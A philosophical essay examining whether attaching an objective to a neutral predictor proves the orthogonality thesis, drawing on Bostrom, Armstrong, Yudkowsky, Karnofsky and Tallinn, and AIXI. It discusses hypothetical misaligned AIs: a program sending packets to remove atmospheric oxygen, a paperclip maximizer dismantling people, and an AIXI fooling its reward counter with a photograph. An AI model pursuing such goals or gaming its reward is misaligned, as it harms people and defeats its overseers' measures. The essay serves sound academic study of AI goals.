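# What wrapping a goal around a neutral predictor shows about the orthogonality thesis

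## The orthogonality thesis and the predictor with a goal attached

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is true, a very intelligent agent might devote itself to curing malaria or to counting sand, and someone who knew only how intelligent it was could not tell which. People argue about the thesis mainly because of artificial intelligence. The thesis conflicts with the hope that a clever enough machine would work out for itself what is worth doing.

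One argument for the orthogonality thesis starts with a machine that only makes predictions. Someone attaches a short program that gets the machine's prediction for each available action, scores the predicted results under some rule, and carries out the action with the best score. The rule can reward anything, from human health to paperclips, without affecting the quality of the predictions. The same intelligence therefore seems able to serve any goal. Whether this proves the thesis depends largely on how the thesis is worded, and its defenders have worded it in more than one way.

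### What the thesis claims

Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* and gave it its usual wording: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Axes are orthogonal when moving along one doesn't change the position on the other, so the thesis is that an agent could in principle have nearly any final goal, however intelligent it was. His examples are an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, one that calculates decimal places of pi forever, and one that maximizes the number of paperclips in all the space and time it can affect. Much of the later literature uses the paperclip example.

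Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to given ends, whatever those ends are. His example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit holds that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the thesis is about planning and the man could still plan superbly. He treats moral truths in the same way. Even if some of them would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, an agent might plan flawlessly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

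In a footnote, Bostrom explains that by "possible" he means logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice even for people who knew how to build one. The thesis as he words it would be true even if intelligence and goals were strongly correlated across all the AIs anyone ever builds. The name has probably misled readers about this, since "orthogonal" suggests "uncorrelated" in statistics.

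That matters for judging a recent objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic for assuming an "absolute separation" of intelligence from values. The paper argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, so evolved intelligence already has values in it. This may well be right about organisms, and it bears on which agents evolution, or a process like it, is likely to produce, but it does not show that other combinations of intelligence and values are impossible.

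Bostrom allows for some "weak constraints". A very dim system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds that a set of motivations may need to be "functionally integrated" with an agent's decision-processes for the agent to "have" them. He mentions this last condition in passing, as a point about processing power, but it causes more difficulty when the goal sits in a separate piece of code.

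Stuart Armstrong writes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. He therefore excludes two kinds of goal. The first kind refers to the agent's own intelligence, either directly ("I want to be much less efficient!") or through other people, as when an agent wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. The second kind is so complex that it cripples the agent. An agent will not function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. With these goals excluded, Armstrong defends the claim that "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals".

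Armstrong limits the thesis to high intelligence because an agent can always be made stupider, so only the high end is in dispute. He also considers only which agents could exist, not how their goals and intelligence change together over time. He makes a weaker claim about agents that humans could actually build, which is that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on their goals. He says he has made the restricted thesis more likely for those agents, but not that he has proved it.

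*Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, also divides the thesis into a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that for each tractable goal, some possible agent pursues that goal with high intelligence. A goal is tractable if a mind can make headway on it with the computing power it has. The strong form adds that such an agent need be no more complicated or inefficient than the goal itself requires. To show that making paperclips is tractable, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay humanity a fortune for every paperclip it makes. Humans would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would remember to harvest food in the meantime and do whatever science the job required.

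The strong form could be false even if the weak form is true. Suppose an agent could stay devoted to making paperclips only if a blind spot kept it from seeing how pointless they were, and that blind spot also made it worse at thinking. The agent might still be very intelligent, which is enough for the weak form, but an agent making paperclips for pay would outthink it. Yudkowsky would also count it against the thesis if an agent found it especially hard to ensure that it kept wanting paperclips, or to build a successor that wanted them.

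The tractability condition also excludes some goals. Nobody knows how to make a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible, and no payment would change that. Nor can anyone make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Armstrong is more permissive about impossible goals. He thinks an intelligence could have one, such as disproving a basic rule of logic, and would spend its time on the nearest sensible version of the task. The disagreement matters little to either position, since both are existence claims. Yudkowsky says explicitly that he means "at least one possible agent" in the whole space of designs, so one suitable design per goal would be enough. He accepts that some designs can't have every goal, and gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can only care about functions of its own sensory data.

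### How the construction works

Yudkowsky breaks the paperclip problem into two questions: how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that would produce many. Both are questions of fact, and someone who hates paperclips can answer them as well as someone who loves them. The construction has a separate component for each question.

The first piece is a predictor, a system that answers questions about what is or would be the case, including what would follow from an action. Older writing often says "oracle", which means a predictor of superhuman ability that answers questions. The second piece is the wrapper, an outer program that queries the predictor about possible actions and takes the one that scores best. The scores come from an objective, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Predictor, wrapper and objective together make up the composite. It runs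 as follows:

1. The wrapper lists the available actions.
2. For each action it queries the predictor, which returns the possible outcomes and a probability for each.
3. It scores every outcome by the objective, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results for that action.
4. It carries out the action with the highest total.

An early version appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an email exchange between Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype. Karnofsky argued that a very powerful AI could be as tame as Google Maps, which plans a route but leaves the driving to the user. He wrote the idea down as a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, calls a prediction function on each action in a fixed list, scores the predicted outcomes and reports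 the highest-scoring action to the user. Karnofsky said that only the prediction function would have to do anything beyond the abilities of the humans and computers of the day.

Tallinn worried that someone could turn such an oracle into an agent just by connecting a "trivial 'master' program" to it. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the oracle for the best packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. When Tallinn asked whether the extension really was trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", since a program that only sends packets of data might achieve less than a well-funded human with a body. A year later, in a passage that *Tools versus agents* quotes, Karnofsky explained the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, but the tool then summarises the calculation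 for a person, while the agent executes the action.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls these parts the Predictor and the Scaffold. The proposed Predictor would be trained to estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed body of data, with the effects of its answers kept out of the training signal. Any agency goes into the Scaffold, which is ordinary code outside the Predictor that people can inspect. The Scaffold is mainly for safety, and withholds an answer when the Predictor's estimate of the harm from releasing it passes a threshold. But the paper acknowledges that its guarantees about the Predictor do not stop anyone from using the Predictor in an agentic system. The design is still partly a list of requirements, so it is some way from a working product, though much closer than Karnofsky's few lines were.

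In symbols, the composite's choice is

`a* = argmax over a of Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)`

Here `a` is an action on the list and `o` is an outcome. `P(o | a)` is the probability the predictor assigns to `o` if the wrapper takes action `a`. `U(o)` is the score the objective gives to `o`, which economists call its utility. `Σₒ` means to add up over all outcomes, and "argmax over a" picks the action with the largest sum, which is `a*`.

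The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls the same sum the expected utility of an act, and uses it in an account of how people ought to choose when they are unsure what will happen. The wrapper in the composite computes this sum whether or not anyone ought to choose this way.

The objective has to specify how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. In the encyclopedia's example, someone is going for a walk and the probability of rain is 0.6. She scores a dry walk with an umbrella at 5, a wet walk at 0, and a dry walk with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected score of 5 and leaving it has 4, so she takes it. If the scores were 4, 2 and 8, her order of preference would be the same, but she would leave the umbrella, because taking it would have an expected score of 4 and leaving it 4.4.

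Decision theorists disagree about which of two readings of `P(o | a)` a rational agent should use. The evidential reading is how likely the outcome is, given the news that the action has happened, and the causal reading is what the action would bring about. People carry umbrellas when rain is on the way, so an umbrella is evidence of rain but doesn't cause it. A naive composite that scored rain highly and used the evidential reading would choose carrying an umbrella as a way to make it rain. The construction therefore needs a predictor that can predict what an action would cause.

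### Build, plant or wait

Take a predictor that knows about three actions. Its answers fit in a small table.

| Action | Predicted outcomes |
|---|---|
| Build | 100 paperclips with probability 0.8, otherwise nothing |
| Plant | 50 trees with probability 0.9, otherwise nothing |
| Wait | 10 paperclips and 10 trees for certain |

The first objective scores an outcome by its number of paperclips. Building has an expected score of 0.8 × 100 = 80, planting has 0 and waiting has 10, so the wrapper builds. The second objective replaces the first and counts trees instead. Building now has an expected score of 0, planting has 0.9 × 50 = 45 and waiting has 10, so the wrapper plants. A third objective subtracts a point for each paperclip.

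| Objective | Build | Plant | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most paperclips | 80 | 0 | 10 | Build |
| Most trees | 0 | 45 | 10 | Plant |
| Fewest paperclips | −80 | 0 | −10 | Plant |

The probabilities in the predictor's table stay the same when the objective changes, even to its exact opposite. The predictor is goal-neutral by stipulation, meaning that its answers do not favour one objective over another.

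An objective can also favour waiting. For example, if an objective gives one point to any outcome with at least ten paperclips and nothing to the rest, building scores 0.8, planting 0 and waiting 1. An objective can therefore include a preference for safe bets, and the predictor needs no information about that preference.

The tree-lover and the paperclip-hater both plant, so someone who saw only that choice could not tell which objective was installed. A fourth action that was certain to yield 60 trees and 5 paperclips would distinguish them, because the tree-lover would switch to it and the paperclip-hater would keep planting. More generally, Levine (2026) notes in the survey *Math for AI safety* that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal and a world model.

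Levine describes one standard picture of an agent that closely resembles the composite, consisting of a world-model, a utility function, and a policy that maximises expected utility. He writes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and that a drone with a friendly goal and a wrong map will set the pizza down in traffic. The composite can fail in the same way if it keeps its paperclip objective but has a worse predictor. If that predictor puts the chance of a successful build at 0.05 when the true figure is 0.8, building now appears to be worth 5 paperclips. The wrapper therefore waits and collects 10, when building would have yielded an expected 80. The composite is now worse at achieving the same goal, so changing the predictor has moved it along Bostrom's axis of intelligence, whereas changing the objective would move it along his axis of goals.

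Three actions are easy to list, but if the wrapper had to plan twenty steps ahead with three options at each step, it would face about 3.5 billion sequences. Real choices offer far more than three options. Levine calls the assumption of unbounded computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture. To do anything impressive, a composite would need a way to propose promising actions without trying them all, and much of what people ordinarily call intelligence might lie in that ability.

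### The question in two parts

The dispute is over what the arithmetic shows about minds, if anything, and probably not over the arithmetic itself. Armstrong uses an oracle in this way to argue for the thesis. A doubter can reply that the predictor has no goal, the objective has no intelligence, and combining them does not produce a mind with both. The wordings above do not settle the dispute. Armstrong's informal test is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals. A composite with a good enough predictor would pass this test. Bostrom's condition that motivations be "functionally integrated" with decision-making is harder to apply. The objective steers every choice the composite makes, but anyone can replace it in a second, and the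 predictor would go on giving the same answers.

Some philosophers build reasonable ends into the definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky says this definition changes nothing about what a paperclip-maker could do. If it can build Dyson spheres, structures that would capture a star's whole energy output, it is just as powerful under any description. One could say the same of Tallinn's master program, since the oxygen would be gone whether or not the thing that removed it counted as a mind. But someone who took the thesis to be about what intelligence does to the ends of the being that has it might feel that the composite doesn't bear on it. This leaves open whether a predictor with a goal attached amounts to a mind with that goal and, if it doesn't, whether we lose anything the thesis was supposed to provide.

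## The view that the construction proves the thesis

Stuart Armstrong treats a predictor with a goal attached as a single agent that has the goal. If he is right and the predictor is possible, the orthogonality thesis follows in a few steps.

### The oracle argument

Armstrong makes the argument in one paragraph of the published version of *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), under the heading "Oracles show the way". By an oracle he means a superintelligent AI whose answers about the world are accurate. Let G be any goal he hasn't already excluded. With the premises numbered, he reasons as follows:

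1. An oracle can exist.
2. A human-level AI with goal G can exist.
3. That AI can ask the oracle what would result from different decisions, and then take the decision that best accomplishes G.
4. The AI and the oracle, working together in this way, are a superintelligent AI with goal G.

So a superintelligent AI with goal G can exist. The reasoning does not depend on what G is, so the conclusion covers every goal a human-level AI could have.

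Chess helps show why the pair might count as superintelligent. A beginner usually has a few dozen legal moves. If a perfect analyst told her how each would turn out, and she always played the best, she would play perfectly without understanding why her moves worked. Outside chess, nobody can list all the options, and a human-level AI might never think of the best one. It could instead ask the oracle which plan would accomplish the most of G. That is still a question about the world, though an oracle that could answer it would also be a very good planner.

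The argument also implies that if no superintelligent AI with goal G can exist, at least one premise is false. Armstrong thinks the false premise would have to be the one about the oracle. He says that anyone who denies the thesis must hold that nobody can build oracles or general-purpose planners, or redirect a superintelligent AI's planning ability to a new purpose. He finds this hard to believe because every superintelligence has to predict what its possible actions would do and choose among them. Someone who denies the thesis would have to say that only AIs with certain goals can have this general skill, and that they would lose it if their goals changed.

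Someone who denies the thesis could still accept that oracles are possible. She could deny that a human-level AI can have goal G, or that an oracle paired with such an AI amounts to a superintelligence with that goal. The reversed argument works only against someone who accepts both claims.

### Generate, predict and select

Armstrong (2012) had made a similar point about control a year earlier, in *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*. If every superintelligence will inevitably converge on the true morality, then its makers can do nothing to stop it converging. Armstrong told a critic that the argument was "kinda neat" rather than strong. Yudkowsky replied with a sharper version, saying that anyone who denies the thesis must also believe that, for every criterion but one, "it is mysteriously impossible to build any computational system" that generates possible actions,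 predicts their consequences and selects among them by that criterion. Armstrong answered that he was calling this the "no Oracle, no general planning" position.

The word "mysteriously" matters because generating actions and predicting their consequences are the same job whether the system then counts paperclips or trees, and selecting an action only requires comparing numbers. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say which of these operations breaks down when the criterion changes, and why. Another commenter gave the more ordinary example of software that lets a robot map its surroundings and locate itself on the map, which works equally well in a robot that rescues people and in one that hunts them down.

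Yudkowsky's sentence addresses someone who thinks that only one criterion can work, but a person can reject the thesis while believing much less. Armstrong separates two views that conflict with the thesis. *Convergence* holds that all the superintelligences humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. *Incompleteness* holds that there are large categories of goals that none of these superintelligences could have. Incompleteness is enough to contradict the thesis, at least for AIs that humans could build, and Armstrong concedes that his main argument against convergence is weaker against incompleteness. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he argues only against guaranteed convergence. Even if every claim he attributes to people who deny the thesis were false, the post says, the motives of superintelligences might still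 be strongly correlated, as human motives are. That seems right, but a correlation wouldn't refute a thesis about which agents are possible.

A commenter on the 2012 draft of Armstrong's paper suggested that an AI might need "philosophical ability" to improve itself past a certain point, and that this ability might lead it to settle on one goal as the right one. The commenter argued that good philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and that a perfect one might decide that every goal except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain was arbitrary. Armstrong asked why this was any more plausible than the same claim about mathematical ability. A second commenter asked how avoiding arbitrary goals would help an agent achieve the goal it already had.

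The oracle argument can still work even if the suggestion is right and the oracle becomes superhuman only through philosophy that convinces it that pleasure is the one worthwhile goal. As long as the oracle answers accurately, the AI that consults it can go on making paperclips. The suggestion threatens the argument only if the oracle's convictions affect its answers, for example by making it lie or keep quiet about paperclips. Wei Dai, replying directly to Yudkowsky's sentence, raised a more practical doubt, that the only workable routes to superintelligence might severely limit its goals.

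### A paperclip maximizer made of factual questions

In his encyclopedia entry, Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect that prediction and planning don't require any particular values. He breaks paperclip-making into two questions, both factual, and so describes a paperclip maximizer as "constructed entirely out of is-questions".

The phrase comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who noticed that writers on morality slide from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. Hume held that nobody can get an "ought" from an "is" alone. Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim that people can answer a large class of questions without settling what is good or better. For example, someone can look out of the window to see whether it is sunny without first deciding whether it is better to be outside, though that decision may depend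 on the sunshine.

On Yudkowsky's account, a paperclip maximizer has no view about what is good or justified, because none of its computations are about that. If it took a person apart for the atoms, the only reason would be that this leads to more paperclips, and if it rewrote its own code, it would choose the new code by how many paperclips would follow. One could object that a very intelligent system would notice that happiness is better justified as a goal. This objection depends on the system having its own view of what is good, with paperclips in the place where people put happiness, and Yudkowsky rejects that picture.

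The construction helps answer an argument that many moral realists, who think there are objective moral facts, find natural. As one commenter on Armstrong's post summarised it, morality is just what one ought to do, so anyone who knows what is moral, and isn't weak-willed, will do it. On this argument, a superintelligence will know more facts than people do, including moral facts, so it will behave better than they do. Suppose that an oracle does know the moral facts. The wrapper never requests them, and its code wouldn't use them if it received them. The knowledge could change what the composite does only if knowing a moral truth were enough to motivate any system that had it. Some philosophers may believe this, but they would need to explain how the motivation gets into a loop that compares totals.

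"Which action would yield the most paperclips?" is a factual question, but answering it doesn't carry out the action. A system that only answered questions would print the name of the action and stop, as Karnofsky's tool was meant to. The composite therefore also needs a line of code that executes the winning action. A critic could say that the "ought" is now in this line. Yudkowsky could answer that a thermostat switches on the heating without any opinion about whether the room ought to be warmer. Both descriptions fit the machine, and its behavior is the same under either.

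The essay *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis* accepts this argument for a system's final goal but finds it weak for the process of pursuing that goal. This objection would be serious if a system couldn't plan well without taking on some moral commitments. That claim would need evidence about how real systems learn to plan, because the two factual questions don't imply it.

### AIXI, the formal case

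The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, in 2000. The agent has a universal predictor, a planner, and a reward signal that a designer can connect to almost anything. At each step it acts and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It aims to collect as much total reward as it can.

The predictor is Solomonoff induction, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the world. It discards the programs that conflict with what the agent has seen and weights the rest by length, with each extra bit halving a program's weight. It learns very fast. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), if someone who knew the true odds would make `E` errors predicting a sequence, Solomonoff induction makes at most `E` plus an amount that grows like the square root of `E`.

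The planner comes from the Bellman equations, the standard way of working out the best action when the agent will have more choices to make later. The equations normally require the true probabilities. Hutter's main idea in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* was to put the universal predictor's probabilities in their place. The resulting rule for choosing the action at step `k`, when the last step is `m`, is

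`aₖ = argmax over aₖ of Σ(oₖrₖ) … max over aₘ of Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))`

In this formula, `o` is an observation, `r` is a reward and `q` is a program `ℓ(q)` bits long. The last sum covers the programs that would produce exactly that history of observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. The earlier sums average over what the agent might see, and each "max" stands for the agent's best choice at that later step.

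Suppose one step is left and only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen. One is 10 bits long and the other 13, so the shorter gets eight times the weight, or 8/9 against 1/9. In the shorter program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the longer one, the right lever gives 5 and the left gives nothing. Pulling left has an expected reward of about 0.89 and pulling right about 0.56, so AIXI pulls left. If the right lever gave 10 in the longer program, pulling right would have an expected reward of about 1.11 and AIXI would switch.

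To make AIXI produce paperclips, a designer would connect its reward to a device that counts paperclips. Connecting the reward to a device that counts trees instead would make AIXI plant trees, with no change to the formula. Armstrong takes this to show that the thesis seems true for purely theoretical agents.

AIXI is an imperfect example because its predictor has to predict rewards as well as observations. The composite's wrapper already contains the rule for scoring outcomes, whereas AIXI has to learn from experience what it gets rewarded for. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI initially treats simple reward functions as exponentially more likely than complicated ones. It can learn a complicated one, but it needs more evidence.

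A bigger difficulty is that AIXI's reward is one of its inputs. In a 2012 draft, Armstrong claimed that AIXI works for "whatever utility function is plugged into" it. A commenter replied that this was false because AIXI can maximise only what arrives through its senses. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs, which need not share anything that a designer could label "paperclip" and count. Armstrong accepted the correction, and in the published paper he wrote of a "reward signal" and restricted the claim to goals that someone can measure. An AIXI connected to a paperclip counter would seek high readings on the counter. If it learned that it could get them by holding a photograph of paperclips in front of the counter's camera, it would do that. Its final goal would be reward whatever the counter measured, and paperclips would be only a means to it.

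Armstrong gives a second theoretical agent that may avoid this problem. It is a supercomputer outside the universe that uses physics to calculate the probable course of events and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. This repeats the oracle argument with unlimited computing power. Because the supercomputer models physical things, its model at least contains paperclips to count.

AIXI is also incomputable, because no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running (*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, 2020). Hutter acknowledges in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI is closer to a theory or a definition than an algorithm. It is "limit-computable", meaning a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody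 could tell when it had settled. Computable versions exist, but they need enormous resources.

The mathematics therefore leaves open whether agents that fit in the physical world have the same freedom. Armstrong tries to settle this by imagining an AIXI-like agent that designs a smaller AI to serve its goal. Yudkowsky says there is no known reason why scaling down to realistic computing power should succeed for agents that promote happiness and fail for agents that make paperclips. By his account, the best formal designs as of early 2017 were still far from realistic, taking time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. He is probably right that anyone who denies the thesis should explain why scaling down would favour certain goals. But nobody has yet done it for either kind of agent.

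The LessWrong wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* objects that AIXI treats itself as separate from the world, which is a further idealisation. Only observations and actions pass between AIXI and the world, while a real machine is a physical object that its surroundings can alter or break.

People often call AIXI the most intelligent agent possible, but this is true only in a narrow sense. *From AGI to ASI* states that no agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. Another agent may do better in a particular environment. The corresponding measure of intelligence is that same average, so AIXI ranks highest by definition. The measure also assumes something close to Bostrom's instrumental sense of intelligence, so a philosopher who defines intelligence as including sensible ends would reject it.

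### One predictor for every objective

The construction supports a claim with a particular logical form, which is stronger than the form of the thesis. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", the two are

`∃p ∀U: predictor p with objective U attached pursues U with high intelligence`

`∀U ∃x: agent x pursues U with high intelligence`

The first statement is that one predictor serves every objective. The second is that every objective has some agent, possibly a different one each time. This is the weak form of the thesis when U ranges over the tractable goals. The first implies the second, because the agent for any objective can be the composite of `p` and that objective. The converse doesn't hold, just as every door in a building can have a key that opens it without there being a master key.

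The earlier example of paperclips and trees shows how the two can differ. Suppose predictor A is right about building but puts the chance of a successful planting at 0.05, when it is really 0.9. Predictor B is right about planting but puts the chance of a successful build at 0.05, when it is really 0.8. Both are right about waiting. The table shows what each composite does and its true expected result.

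| | Paperclip objective | Tree objective |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | Builds: 80 paperclips | Waits: 10 trees |
| Predictor B | Waits: 10 paperclips | Plants: 45 trees |

Each objective has a composite that achieves it well, but neither predictor works well for both. Someone could join the two predictors into a larger program that uses A for paperclips and B for trees. This works for any finite number of objectives, though each added predictor makes the program larger. If there is no limit on the number of objectives, the joined program might have to be infinitely long.

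If the construction is sound, it establishes the weak form. If it fails because no predictor is goal-neutral, the weak form could still be true, since each goal might have an agent of some other design. The oracle argument doesn't need a single neutral predictor. It would work if each goal had its own oracle, good enough at the questions that matter for that goal. Finding a bias in one predictor therefore weakens one argument for the thesis but doesn't refute the thesis.

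The strong form is harder to derive from the construction. It requires an agent no more complicated or inefficient than its goal demands, and an oracle that can answer any question about the world is far more than an agent needs to count the sand on Boracay. The construction does give the strong form some indirect support, since replacing one short objective with another makes the composite no bigger. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues against the strong form on different grounds. It claims that among agents that survive, improve themselves and compete, goals that depend on intelligence and on keeping options open have a Darwinian advantage. Even if this is true of the agents that win such a competition, a paperclip maximizer would still be possible.

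None of this shows how likely any goal is. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* reports two small polls that suggest readers often misunderstand this. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The post acknowledges that respondents may have misread the first question. Some defenders do distinguish what is possible from what is likely. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents the thesis as a claim about what a superintelligence could pursue in principle. It separately claims that current methods can in practice produce an enormous variety of goals.

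### Where the human-level AI gets its goal

Armstrong attaches his oracle to a human-level AI that already has goal G, while the wrapper in the composite is a few lines of code. His argument is therefore about making an agent more intelligent, and the agent's goal has to come from somewhere else. This makes the argument well suited to answering his main opponents, who think that a sufficiently intelligent mind will become moral. They can hardly deny that people have terrible goals, or that an AI about as intelligent as a person might have them too. Attaching the oracle then makes that AI more intelligent without changing its goal.

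He gives several reasons to think that a human-level AI could have almost any goal. If a designer writes the AI's goal into it as an explicit utility function, the designer can write a different one. Many designs have no such function, and for these he argues from the variety of human goals. Humanity includes religious saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants", and he argues that if even one person has ever had a goal, someone who could build human-level AI could build one with the same goal, for example by making a digital copy of that person's brain. Designers could then push the goal further by rewarding increasingly extreme behaviour. More speculatively, they might take a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives and redirect the obsession to paperclips.

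The variety of human motives is good evidence that intelligence at our level is compatible with very different goals, but weaker evidence that it is compatible with single-minded ones. Even a fanatical collector wants to eat and have friends, and perhaps no human has ever had paperclips as a sole final goal. Armstrong reaches stranger goals with other devices, such as an "anti-agent" whose only aim is to frustrate somebody else's plans. He thinks these devices would almost certainly cover every goal humans can comprehend, though perhaps not every goal there is.

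Armstrong's most revealing device starts from a person with a gun to their head, who will work hard at almost anything the gunman wants and is no less intelligent for it. He proposes putting both parties into one program. The gunman's part can be simple, because it only has to measure progress towards G and punish or erase the other part when progress is poor. The other part is a human-level AI that values its own survival above everything, so it works for G. Armstrong expects that if this part were anything like a human, it would soon adopt G as its own, as hostages sometimes do with their captors' aims. Until then, the part that does the thinking does not value G for its own sake and would stop working for it as soon as the threat was gone.

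## The view that the goal has only been moved outside the mind

In Armstrong's program with a gunman inside it, the part that does the thinking doesn't care about G, which matters only to a part that hardly thinks. A critic can say much the same about the composite, because its predictor has no final goal and its objective has no intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is about things that are intelligent and also have a given goal, and no part of this machine is both intelligent and aimed at making paperclips. Similarly, a foolish client with a brilliant lawyer may win every case, but this doesn't show that one person can be both brilliant and foolish.

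People who doubt the thesis often think that intelligence changes the goals of the being that has it. The critic can also argue that the construction could never reveal such a change, even if every real mind underwent one, because it prevents the predictor's intelligence from affecting the objective. On this view, the construction separates the goal from intelligence instead of combining them.

Critics who say the goal has only been moved outside the mind may be making different objections. Some think the composite isn't a mind. Others would accept that it is a mind of some sort, but say it can't ask whether its goal is worth pursuing, as a generally intelligent being could. Moral realists may hold that a mind that really grasped the moral facts would act on them, so no such mind could devote itself to paperclips. A critic can hold any of these views without the others.

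### Whether the composite is one agent

Armstrong says a system has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. This test depends only on what the system brings about. He calls the definition "somewhat informal" and says that deciding what counts as a goal-based agent is very tricky.

Suppose the paperclip composite starts in a town with a wire factory, then in a town with no factory, and then in a town where its only machine has broken. If its predictor is good, it ends up with a lot of paperclips each time, so it passes Armstrong's test. The objective does nothing by itself. The predictor by itself produces accurate answers on any subject, so if it has any goal by this test, that goal is accuracy. By this test, then, the critic is right that no part has the goal of making paperclips, but the system as a whole still has it.

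The test can't always distinguish a final goal from a means. An ice cream seller makes ice cream in all sorts of circumstances, but stops if nobody pays her. An observer would have to vary her pay as well to discover that she is working for money. The captive in Armstrong's gunman program is like the seller. The ordinary composite makes paperclips without any payment or threat that could be removed. It is therefore a better example of a system with an arbitrary final goal, although it is much simpler.

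Armstrong also treats committees and corporations as agents when they act like agents. A company can want to enter a new market even if most of its employees don't care. Many people would accept this and still deny that the company has a mind. Bostrom's thesis may not require one, because he words it in terms of "possible agents". He also allows for a system so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire, and suggests "optimization process" as a more neutral name for it. The composite seems to qualify under that wording. But Bostrom also concludes that "synthetic minds" can have goals as bizarre as counting sand, and a critic could fairly ask how a claim about optimization processes supports a claim about minds.

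Yudkowsky's reply, that redefining "intelligent" doesn't change what a system can do, is harder to escape. It is a good reply to anyone who hopes that a paperclip-maker would be harmless because it doesn't deserve the word, but it is less effective against someone who cares about the word because she wants to know what minds are like. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) offers her some support. It argues that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. On this view, people who call behaviour intelligent are partly judging it desirable, so a purely instrumental definition would itself reflect a choice of values rather than a neutral starting point.

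However, the values behind a definition needn't be the goals of the systems that meet it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definition favours paid work over other kinds, but a system could meet it while wanting nothing except paperclips. To exclude such a system, a definition would have to mention the system's own ends. Yudkowsky says that someone who rejects the thesis on these grounds should expect the paperclip-maker to do some task worse because its mind isn't intact. If there is no such task, the dispute about whether it has a mind makes no difference to what it does.

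### Beliefs and desires in people

Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. A person who knows there is beer in the fridge won't go and get it unless she also wants it. If Hume was right, people resemble the composite, because their beliefs about the world and the effects of their actions contain no goals, and their desires for some results over others contain no intelligence. The critic's reasoning would then imply that no human is an intelligent agent with a goal. To avoid this conclusion, the critic has to explain why a separate desire belongs to the person when a separate objective doesn't belong to the composite.

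She could reject Hume's account of people, as Kant did. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) summarises Kant as holding that greater rationality brings both better insight into what is moral and better motivation to act on it. If a belief can produce a motive in this way, people have something the composite lacks, because no answer from the predictor can give the composite a new aim.

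She could also keep most of Hume's account and point out that in people, beliefs and desires affect each other. Someone who visits a slaughterhouse may stop wanting meat. People's wants also affect what they learn, and if *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is right about organisms, needs have shaped learning for as long as learning has existed. In the composite, the objective has no effect on the predictor, and the predictor's answers affect which action is chosen without changing the objective.

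This is probably the critic's best answer, though it doesn't apply to every objective. An objective could award points for whatever the predictor expects people to approve of after long reflection. The composite would then pursue different things as the predictor learned more. The rule for awarding points would still be fixed, and it is hard to say whether people have such a fixed rule underneath their changing wants. One commenter on Armstrong's 2012 draft doubted that people have goals in the sense of a definite ranking of outcomes that they actually use to decide.

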